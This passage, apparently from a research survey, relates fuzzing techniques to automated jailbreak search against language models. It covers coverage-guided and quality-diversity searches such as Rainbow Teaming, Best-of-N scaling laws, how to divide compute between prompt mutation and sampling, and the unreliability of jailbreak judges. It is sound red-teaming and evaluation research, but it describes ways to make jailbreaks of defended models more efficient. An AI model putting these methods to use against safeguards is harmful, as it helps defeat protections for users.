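These results do not show that coverage rises because safety training fails. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no such training, yet neuron coverage rose more on Pythia (24%) than on Llama-2 (19%). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual wording of jailbreak templates may be part of the reason. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would separate the two explanations. If coverage rose just as much, a search guided by coverage would collect unusually worded prompts, whether or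 not they brought the model closer to a harmful answer.

Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to guide a jailbreak search. They started with five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 write ten new versions in each of five rounds. One search continued from the version that added the most coverage, and the other from a version picked at random. By the fifth round, the guided search had 32 successful prompts and the random one had 12.

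However, the guided search already led by 6 to 2 after the first round, when both searches had only rewritten the starting prompts and coverage had not yet influenced any choice. That early lead was probably luck, and a chance difference that large makes the final gap hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

### A test of the keep rule

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing coverage in the role it has in AFL. It defines nine coverage measures for language models, based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty about its next word. Its search mutates a prompt and records the mutated prompt as a finding if the model's answer is untrue or toxic. Otherwise, the prompt joins the queue only if it adds coverage. One baseline makes that last decision at random, so the two searches differ only in their rule for keeping prompts.

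On a set of factual questions for Llama-2-7B, the random rule produced failures in 60% of tests, while the measure that counts neurons activated at any point in the answer produced them in 86%. That measure was the best of the nine in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. Across all datasets, failure rates on Llama-2-7B averaged 76% for the coverage-guided searches and 57% for the baselines. On Vicuna, another open model, they averaged 49% and 43%.

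The reason for the gain is unclear. In another of their experiments, coverage by this measure exceeded 90% after 1,000 prompts generated from a single category of questions. If coverage rises as quickly during a search, few later prompts can add to it, and the queue will consist mostly of early ones. The gain might then come from keeping fewer mutants, regardless of which ones are kept. A comparison with a rule that accepts the same share of prompts at random would test this. Wrong answers to trivia questions are also much more common than jailbreaks of a well-defended model, so partial progress matters less when searching for wrong answers.

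### A signal of progress from inside the model

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) measures progress more directly. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the model's activations as the model processes a prompt, before it generates a reply. A high score means that the activations resemble those that harmful requests usually produce. Processing a prompt involves no random sampling, so this score should vary much less between repeated attempts than a judge's verdict on the reply.

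The researchers put 4,000 harmful requests into jailbreak templates not used to build the score, then sorted the resulting prompts into ten groups by score. Groups with lower scores tended to have higher success rates on all three models in this analysis. The rank correlation between score and success rate ranged from −0.98 to −0.93, where −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite.

Averaging over groups of 400 prompts removes most of the noise, so the score must predict a single prompt's outcome less well than these correlations suggest. The prompts also used 20 different templates, and some of the correlation may come from a few templates that work well and score low. A search often has to choose between two slightly different versions of the same template, so a correlation within each template would be more informative.

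The analysis left out the two most resistant models because too few prompts succeeded against them. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, only 14 of 4,000 prompts (0.35%) succeeded. Those 14 did have a lower average score than the failures (0.63 against 0.96), which is encouraging because a search most needs help on resistant models.

Xu and colleagues also built a search around the score. Their search found jailbreaks for 96% of requests on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 48% for LLM-Fuzzer, but the two searches also mutate prompts differently, so the score may not explain the whole difference. The score measures fitness and does not distinguish between kinds of failure. In experiments by Fioraldi and colleagues, search guided by fitness alone did worse than novelty search.

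### The MAP-Elites archive

A tester without access to the model's internals can define categories by hand and look for the best prompt in each. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It stores solutions in a grid called an archive, with one cell for each combination of categories. As *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets it out, the algorithm works like this:

1. Create some starting solutions, score them and put each in the cell for its category.
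2. Pick a solution from the archive at random.
3. Mutate it.
4. Score the new solution and determine its category.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the new solution scores higher than the one in it, store the new solution there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the archive holds one prompt, with a score of 0.6, in cell A. A mutation produces a prompt that belongs in cell B and scores 0.2. The algorithm keeps it because B is empty. The next mutant belongs in A and scores 0.5, so the algorithm discards it, even though it scores higher than the prompt in B. A third belongs in B and scores 0.4, so it replaces the prompt there. Prompts compete only within a cell, so the archive preserves weak prompts in unfamiliar categories, which may later lead to strong ones.

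*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses ten types of risk and ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells. It changes the algorithm in two main ways. First, the search picks the new prompt's cell before mutating, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak, and then asks a language model to rewrite the parent prompt to fit. Second, a judge compares the replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, replacing the comparison of scores, and the search keeps the prompt whose reply is more harmful.

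After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as successful. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also defines an attack's behaviour by risk and style, using the risk categories of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

### What the ablations found

The search by Samvelyan and colleagues discards a mutant if its wording is too close to its parent's, which happens about a quarter of the time. They ran the search three times with this filter and three times without it. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set share word sequences, so a lower score means more variety.

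| Version | Success rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search copied effective prompts into many cells with few changes. The categories overlap, so one prompt can count as several kinds of attack. A full archive may therefore contain far fewer than 100 separate weaknesses, much as thousands of "unique" crashes can come from a few bugs.

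Two other versions tested the archive's role in generating prompts. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full search on Llama 2. In a separate experiment on trivia questions, writing from scratch filled 90% of the cells instead of 97% and lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.79. Prompts from one category evidently help the search find prompts in another. Neither version replaced the grid with a single pool of the same size, so part of the benefit may come from reusing earlier prompts, whether or not they are sorted into categories.

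A third ablation replaced the comparisons with a graded score, the probability that Llama Guard assigns to a reply being unsafe. Success rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited Llama Guard's errors. The score also quickly reached its maximum of 1, after which few new prompts could enter the archive. Graded scores can show partial progress, but a search that optimizes one needs a different judge to check its results.

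Samvelyan and colleagues had to list the grid's categories in advance, so a weakness that does not fit the list gets no cell of its own. AFL's coverage does not have this limit, because a program's edges exist whether or not anyone has thought of them.

### Distances and clusters

A search could avoid a fixed list by measuring distances between texts. A model can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The search could apply TensorFuzz's rule to the embeddings of replies and keep a prompt if its reply is farther than the limit L from all earlier replies. Setting L would require repeating prompts to measure how much replies vary by chance. If 20 replies to the same prompt lie up to 0.3 apart, a limit of 0.2 would count some random variation as new behavior.

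Experiments on images suggest that measuring diversity by the distribution of neuron activations can be misleading. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues took 100 images from a 10,000-image test set and added random noise to them to make a new set of the same size. By this measure, the noisy copies were almost as diverse as the original test set. A jailbreak search could similarly fill its corpus with small variations on a few prompts and still score high on diversity.

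Clusters can have the opposite problem. Kim and colleagues used another method to sort the same test set into 40 clusters, and 40 well-chosen images covered them all. Once every cluster is covered, a keep rule based on these clusters would save no more inputs.

Clusters can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary questions, refused requests and successful attacks formed separate clusters in the last layers of Llama-2-7B. They then used clusters to detect attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the detector labelled all 817 harmless questions from a new dataset as attacks. On OPT-125M, it missed 98% of one type of attack. In a search, false alarms like those on Llama-2-7B would make harmless new questions look like progress.

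### A schedule over categories

Once a search has categories, it can use them in a power schedule. In AFLFast's FAST formula, energy (the number of new inputs to generate) is (α/β) × 2^s/f, up to a cap, where α/β is a quality score, s is the number of visits and f is the number of inputs that have fallen into a category. Suppose categories A, B and C have 400, 40 and 4 hits, and each has a quality score of 50 and three visits. Then (α/β) × 2^s is 50 × 2³ = 400 for all of them, and dividing by the hits gives 1, 10 and 100 new prompts.

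Whether this helps depends on why C is rare. If C marks a real weakness, with a jailbreak rate of 5% per prompt against 1% for A and B, the schedule's 111 prompts produce 5.1 jailbreaks on average, compared with 2.6 if they are divided equally. If the rate is instead 1% for C and 5% for A and B, the schedule produces 1.6 on average and an equal division produces 4.1.

Category C might be rare only because the mutating model seldom writes that kind of prompt. When the categories describe prompts, as in Rainbow Teaming, f counts what the mutating model wrote, so it contains no information about the target. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell before each mutation partly because the mutating model could otherwise neglect whole categories. They also favour cells with weak prompts rather than cells with few hits, so the choice depends partly on the target's replies.

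If the categories describe replies, the search should record how many prompts it aimed at each category as well as how many hits it got. The FAST formula treats four hits from five prompts the same as four hits from 400, although the first result suggests an easy weakness that the search has hardly tried and the second suggests a rare behaviour or a labelling error.

Labelling errors can make up most of the hits in a rare category. Suppose C never occurs, but the classifier mislabels 1% of A's 400 cases as C, which produces all four of C's hits. The schedule then allocates 100 of its 111 prompts, or 90%, to seeds that belong to A, the most common category.

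Realistic error rates may be higher. Samvelyan and colleagues used two classifiers to judge four replies to each of 1,000 prompts for specific harmful requests. One classifier counted 66 prompts as successful and the other counted eight. Before giving a rare category a large share of the budget, a search could rerun the few prompts in that category and have a second judge label the replies. Running four prompts five times each takes 20 queries, compared with the 100 at stake.

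### What a substitute must predict

A substitute for coverage is useful if it predicts which failed prompts will lead to jailbreaks after further mutation. It should also distinguish new kinds of jailbreak from repeats. These tasks differ from recognizing jailbreak prompts, which neuron coverage does to some extent, and from predicting whether a prompt will itself succeed, which is what Xu, Roslan and colleagues measured.

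*LeCov* and Zhou and colleagues more directly test whether a coverage rule helps, because they compare it with a random rule inside a working search. *LeCov* searched for untrue and toxic answers, and Zhou and colleagues searched for jailbreaks from only five starting prompts. The Rainbow Teaming ablations support mutating prompts across categories, but they did not test whether a rare category is a better place to search. There is no comparison with a random rule for rules based on distances between replies or on clusters of replies.

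A direct test would take a large sample of failed prompts, split them into high and low groups by the proposed measure, and mutate both groups equally with the same operators. If 2% of the mutants succeed in one group and 1% in the other, each group needs about 2,300 mutants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, each group needs about 23,500. Both figures assume that mutants succeed independently. Mutants of the same prompt probably do not, so mutating many prompts a few times each is better than mutating a few prompts many times.

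## Statistical estimates of what further search will find

If each attempt has probability p of reaching a particular path, reaching it takes 1/p attempts on average, but p is unknown for any path the search has not found yet. A tester still has to decide whether to continue searching, repeat earlier attempts or stop, and the record of past attempts can help if future attempts resemble them.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

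Ecologists surveying rainforest insects never catch every species, so they estimate how many they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing. As in Entropic, a species is a behaviour of the program, here defined by the path an input takes and whether it causes a crash. The paper's main hypothesis is that the rare species found so far provide almost all the information about the species not yet found.

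The Good-Turing estimator applies this hypothesis to a search that has made n attempts, in which f₁ classes of behaviour have appeared exactly once. If an attempt chosen at random had come last, it would have discovered a new class only if no other attempt showed the same class. The chance of choosing such an attempt is f₁/n. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of producing any given class, their order is arbitrary, so f₁/n also estimates the chance that the next attempt will find a new class.

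The algebra gives the same result. If each attempt has probability pᵢ of producing class i, the expected number of classes seen exactly once in n attempts is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that attempt n produces a class that the first n − 1 attempts missed. The probability for attempt n + 1 is slightly lower.

If 12 classes have appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the next attempt has about a 1.2% chance of finding a new class, and the next discovery should take about 83 attempts. The count of 12 is partly luck, and treating it as a Poisson count gives a rough 95% range of 0.6% to 2.1% for that chance. At two cents per attempt, the next new class would cost about $1.67, so the tester should continue only if a new class is worth more than that.

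*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that when a fuzzer has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This is because a first error always belongs to a new class, though most new classes are harmless. The same bound applies to a first jailbreak if no class contains both jailbreaks and other replies.

A simpler bound uses only the number of failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After 1,000 attempts with no success, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%.

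### A week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo

Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The run never crashed the program.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
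| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, but this is a poor guide to when to stop because it can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour check and 31 seconds at the 24-hour check. A user who relied on it might have stopped at 12 hours or continued at 24, but based on the estimates, the better choice was to continue at 12 hours and stop at 24.

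The last row uses Chao1, another estimator from ecology. If S is the number of classes found and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is close to S + f₁²/(2f₂). At 12 hours this gives 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370 paths. But after a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high. The 24-hour estimate of about 5,200 was too low, since AFL later found more. Stopping after a day would still have been reasonable, because six more days added only about 300 paths.

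### Why adaptive search biases the estimates

Both f₁/n and 3/n assume that the probability of each outcome is the same on every attempt. A greybox fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because each seed it adds changes what the next mutation can reach.

The "bad!" program shows how large the error can be. Suppose a fuzzer has generated 100,000 inputs without a crash, and the last of them is the first to begin with "bad". The 3/n bound is 0.003%. Only one path has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.001%. If the fuzzer now uses that last input as a seed and mutates it, the actual chance of a crash is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Nearly all the earlier inputs came from seeds that could not have reached the crash in one mutation, so they are irrelevant to the new seed.

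*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox runs. A tester who stops when such an estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level. The paper developed new estimators that account for the increase in the chance of finding an error during the run.

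Good-Turing can also overestimate the chance of finding something new when one input shows many classes at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's alternative estimator counts the inputs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight FuzzBench programs, the alternative's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's, and testers using Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as those using the alternative. A jailbreak search that gives each reply several labels should likewise count the replies that have at least one label seen only once,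 rather than counting those labels.

Forecasting how quickly discoveries will slow down requires another correction. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffle the inputs within short stretches of a run, where the probabilities change little. They estimate the discovery rate from the shuffled stretches and extend the trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes. On four of five programs, forecasts of up to three times the run's current length had at most a tenth of the error of a standard ecological method.

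A jailbreak search could avoid the problem by setting aside part of its budget for a fixed test. It would freeze its templates, operators and selection rule, then make 300 independent attempts. If all of them failed, the 3/n bound would be 1%, but it would apply only to the frozen search on the same mix of requests.

### The exponential cost of new vulnerabilities

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries grow with computing power. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, four times each, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 20 times each. They also ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, mostly for 96 hours. The experiments took more than four CPU-years.

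The study simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a bug that took one machine 64 minutes counted as taking 32 machines two minutes. This optimistically assumes that the machines share every new seed instantly and lose no time coordinating.

Each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities. A linear fit of additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If each doubling uncovers one more vulnerability, finding three more takes eight times as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many.

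Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes far less extra computing power than finding new ones. With 512 machines, the time needed fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. The study calculated this by dividing the recorded times by 512, so the speedup is more an assumption than a finding.

The pattern for new discoveries has a simple explanation. A black-box fuzzer that makes n attempts can expect to find

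S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

classes. It will probably find class i once n is well above 1/pᵢ. Suppose there are as many classes with probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/2,000 as between 1/2,000 and 1/4,000, and so on. Each doubling of n then brings the same number of new classes within reach. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 classes with probabilities spread in this way and got a nearly straight line. They point out that the rule fails if all classes are equally likely or if only one remains.

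Some programs also deviated from the rule. With AFL, three of the six programs gained fewer new seeds from each doubling than the rule predicts. On Wireshark, a network analysis tool, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster. A 90-day run showed two straight-line phases, and a forecast based on the first would not have predicted the second.

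Better mutation operators may help more than doubling the budget many times, because they can raise the probabilities pᵢ. Sharing discoveries also matters. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 greybox fuzzers without a shared corpus scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers. Parallel jailbreak searches that do not exchange templates could similarly lose much of their advantage.

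### Repeated attempts on a language model

Because a language model's replies vary, the formula for S(n) also applies to repeated attempts on one, with requests in place of classes. If one attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the average failure rate over all requests after n independent attempts is

F(n) = E[(1 − p)ⁿ],

and the expected ASR is 1 − F(n). For any single request, failure becomes exponentially less likely as n grows. The average falls more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining failures come increasingly from the hard ones.

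Suppose p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where the beta function B(a, b) makes the total probability 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)ⁿ only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + n − 1. The average is therefore a ratio of two beta functions:

F(n) = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × n^(−a) for large n,

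where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law with exponent a. After n attempts, most of the remaining requests have p below about 1/n, and the share of requests below that level is proportional to n^(−a).

For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, attempts succeed 5% of the time on average. The failure rate is 29% after 100 attempts, 15% after 400 and 7.6% after 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. If every request had p = 5%, the failure rate after 100 attempts would be 0.6%. Using the average success rate instead of the full distribution would therefore make the model seem far easier to jailbreak on every request than it is.

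### From a power law to a drifting exponent

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) brought this pattern to the attention of jailbreak researchers. Its method makes small random changes to a request and samples a reply to each version, up to 10,000 times. Across several models and types of input, the results followed

−log(ASR) = c × N^(−d),

where N is the number of attempts and c and d are fitted constants. When few requests remain, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is the same power law. The fit allowed forecasts from a tenth of the attempts. For some models, including GPT-4o, the curve bent slightly downwards, which suggests that attacks improved faster than the law predicts.

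A few months later, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained where the law comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They reanalysed the same experiments on 159 harmful requests and confirmed that failure falls exponentially for each request. They also proved that if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(d−1), as it does for a Beta distribution, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent d. The converse holds under mild conditions. Llama 3 8B did not follow the law because the attack succeeded on every request within its budget, which left no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

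Schaeffer and colleagues use this result to forecast from less data. They first fit the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, and then calculate the curve from it. They treat a request with no successes in 100 attempts as having p somewhere below 1%, rather than p = 0. On synthetic data, this method's error in estimating the power-law exponent was about ten times smaller than that of fitting the curve directly. But they generated those data from an exact power law, so the test does not show how well the method works when the data do not follow one.

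*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it is wrong. Biroli attacked five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to each model's internal representation of the prompt. In Biroli's statistical model, the logarithm of a request's success rate roughly follows a normal distribution. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent rises as N grows.

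The difference matters for forecasts. With the values that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula gives an attack failure rate of about 37% and an exponent of 0.5 after 100 attempts. Extending a power law with that exponent to 10,000 attempts predicts 3.7% failure, while Biroli's formula predicts 0.4%. A developer who relied on the power law would overestimate the model's resistance about ninefold. Biroli reports that forecasts from at most 100 attempts held up in separate tests with 10,000 attempts, for two judges and on new requests. This is good evidence for these small models, but it does not settle which distribution describes the larger commercial ones.

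### Forecasts of rare behaviours

The power law depends on the hardest requests, but a developer may worry more about the easiest ones. A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts may later receive millions, and a few of those could be much more effective than any in the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts the risk that a model will produce a given behaviour, using the probability that each test prompt produces it. It extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities, which requires either access to the model's output probabilities or many samples per prompt. It forecasts how likely the worst prompt the model will meet is to produce the behaviour, what share of prompts will exceed a danger threshold, and the overall risk. In one set of tests, based on the probability of revealing keywords, the method predicted how often prompts would exceed thresholds that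 no test prompt had reached.

The assumed shape of the tail matters here too. A log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, which led to severe underestimates of how often dangerous prompts would occur. Biroli's success with a similar distribution does not contradict this, because Biroli's forecasts depend on the hardest requests, while the log-normal forecasts depend on the most effective prompts.

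### When repeats count as separate attempts

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but a hundred identical replies give no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts can differ only if the prompt or the target (including its defences) varies at random. It recommends reporting the number of distinct replies divided by the number of attempts, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

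A low figure means the 3/n bound is too optimistic. If a fixed prompt produces an identical refusal 100 times, n is effectively 1. A high figure is less conclusive, because a model can word the same refusal in 100 ways.

*Depth, Not Breadth* also reports the expected number of attempts needed for the first success. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, the first success in a random ordering comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average. Four successes in 100 attempts give 101/5, or about 20. The paper reports the median of this figure over only the requests with at least one success, so readers also need the share of requests with none.

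### New prompts or more samples

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) studied how to divide computing power between improving prompts and sampling replies. The researchers ran five existing attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests, stored every intermediate prompt, and sampled many replies to each. They could then compare different divisions of the same budget without rerunning the attacks.

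One step of improving a prompt took the same compute as sampling 35 to 392 additional replies. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, took the least. GCG, which uses the target's internal gradients, took the equivalent of 92 replies. Most attacks used nearly all their compute on these steps and then sampled a single reply. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling 100 to 200 replies matched the original results most efficiently. Sampling more replies raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same compute, or reached the same rate with up to 100 times less compute.

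Much of the apparent progress in these attacks may have come from making more attempts. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first one. Evaluations should therefore compare a jailbreak fuzzer with repeated sampling from its starting templates under the same total budget, just as they should compare a power schedule with a random baseline.

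Sampling more replies per request also changed which model seemed safer. Gemma 3 1B resisted GCG better than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per request, but worse with 50.

Repeated sampling has diminishing returns, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling replies to the unmodified requests reached an ASR of 46% after 50 tries and 65% after 1,000. Five steps of a modified GCG followed by 50 replies reached 64%. If each step took as much computation as 92 replies, the usual figure, the total was equivalent to 510 replies. Combining a few optimization steps with moderate sampling therefore took about half the computation of sampling alone.

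The Beta example shows how the best division of queries between new prompts and repeats depends on the effort needed to produce a new prompt. Suppose the success rates of new prompts for one request follow the same distribution as before, with a = 0.5 and b = 9.5. If new prompts take no effort to produce, the search can try 100 different prompts once each, and they all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. One prompt tried 100 times fails every time with probability 29%, because its success rate may be very low. For the same number of queries, new prompts do at least as well on average as repeats, provided the search draws them independently from the same distribution.

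If a new prompt costs as much as m replies and the search tries each prompt r times, a budget of B pays for B/(m + r) prompts. The chance that they all fail is F(r)^(B/(m + r)), so the best r is the one that maximizes −ln F(r)/(m + r). For this distribution, the results are:

| Cost of a new prompt, in replies | Best number of tries per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 35 (PAIR) | about 35 |
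| 92 (GCG) | about 66 |

The exact numbers depend on the invented distribution, and GCG improves one prompt step by step instead of drawing independent ones. But the table helps explain why Best-of-N, whose random changes take almost no compute, tries each version once, while Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling a hundred or more replies for prompts that take a lot of compute to produce. For a search like LLM-Fuzzer, where each mutation takes about one call to another model, trying each template a few times on a request seems reasonable. Biroli likewise finds that sampling more than one reply per version can use less compute, although earlier experiments had found no benefit.

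A search can also choose when to switch prompts as results come in. After n failures with one prompt, the estimated chance that the next try succeeds is a/(a + b + n). In the example, this chance falls from 5% to 2.5% after ten failures and to 0.5% after 90. A search should switch once another try on the old prompt is expected to yield less for the same resources than starting a new one. TurboFuzzLLM applies a rough version of this rule by abandoning a template after a series of failures.

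### Where extrapolation fails

If a search's operators cannot succeed on some requests, say a tenth of them, its failure rate will level off at 10% however many attempts it makes, while a fitted power law continues towards zero. The early data cannot rule out such a plateau, because with 100 attempts per request, a success rate of zero per attempt looks almost the same as one of 0.01%.

Small test sets cause the opposite error. With 100 requests, the last failures may all come from one request, and from then on the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. Biroli suggests that this may explain reports of a switch from power-law to exponential behaviour at large N, in which case the switch would be a property of the test set rather than the model.

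Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, a request that never produces a jailbreak still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 attempts. A curve fitted to those records would partly predict the judge's errors.

The forecasts by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Biroli describe independent attempts, so they do not cover a fuzzer that learns from its results. A new template can suddenly make hard requests easy, just as a new seed can open up unexplored code. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run, the forecast made after ten minutes was 71.7% coverage at fifteen minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. An update to the target can raise or lower the probabilities just as abruptly.

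## Audits of how jailbreak success is measured

Forecasts of jailbreak success depend on records of past success, and in a jailbreak search those records come from a fallible judge. Since 2024, several groups have audited jailbreak research much as Klees and colleagues audited fuzzing. They found some of the same faults, such as small samples, unequal budgets and weak comparisons, as well as serious errors in the judges.

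### Judges compared with human labels

The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) pointed out that this method counts replies that don't refuse but contain little that is harmful. The paper introduced a new judge and measured the bias of several judges, meaning the average difference between a judge's score and a human's. The new judge had almost no bias, and neither did the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another early check, in which three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and replies. The experts' agreement was 95%, and GPT-4's was 88%. In these early checks, automated judges seemed nearly as reliable as people.

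Later audits were less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 replies. The annotators considered about 45% of the replies harmful. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful replies it catches. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

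| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore support a reported ASR of 3% or 53%. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their judging prompt, so stronger judges would probably miss less. The prompt matters a good deal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found substantial differences in how well they matched human labels, although most ran on the same underlying model. The best methods broke the decision into parts instead of asking for one overall verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its prompt and model.

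Gao also tested how easily harmless additions change a verdict. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed 39% to 88% of the general models' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. However, an attack that used the classifier's internal gradients reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of actual attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, then collected human labels for 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, harmless. Four other judges labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests.

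These figures do not describe judges in general, because the sample left out every reply that StrongREJECT rated safe, including nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to label. But the sample resembles the replies that matter in a jailbreak search, where only replies that a judge flags can add a template to the corpus.

### How a search turns judge errors into templates

Yu and colleagues validated GPTFuzzer's judge on 1,540 hand-labelled replies, where it caught 94.12% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.71% of the other replies. However, when GPTFuzzer works on 100 requests at once, it keeps any template that scores above zero, so a single false positive is enough to keep a template that produced no jailbreaks.

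Suppose a template never produces a jailbreak, and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that the judge labels all 100 replies correctly is

(1 − 0.0271)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.064,

so the search keeps the useless template about 94% of the time. The coarse reward rule in MCTS-Explore adds to the problem, because one false positive can earn the same reward as 40 real jailbreaks.

The 94% figure shows how errors compound, but it is probably too high for Llama-2. In their first test of the 77 starting templates, Yu and colleagues recorded only about 96 successes in 7,700 replies from Llama-2. If the same judge scored those replies, its false-positive rate on them was at most about 1.25%, even if every success was an error. The 47 templates with no recorded successes also had no false positives, which would be very unlikely if every template had the same error rate.

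Errors probably cluster in certain templates instead. A judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak, but it may often misclassify a reply that plays the requested role and then withholds the harmful content. Suppose one in ten useless templates produces such replies, and the judge wrongly flags 27.1% of them but makes no errors on the other nine templates. The average error rate is still 2.71%. The search now keeps only about 10% of the useless templates, but each of these appears to work on about 27 requests out of 100, so a selection rule that favours success will choose it repeatedly.

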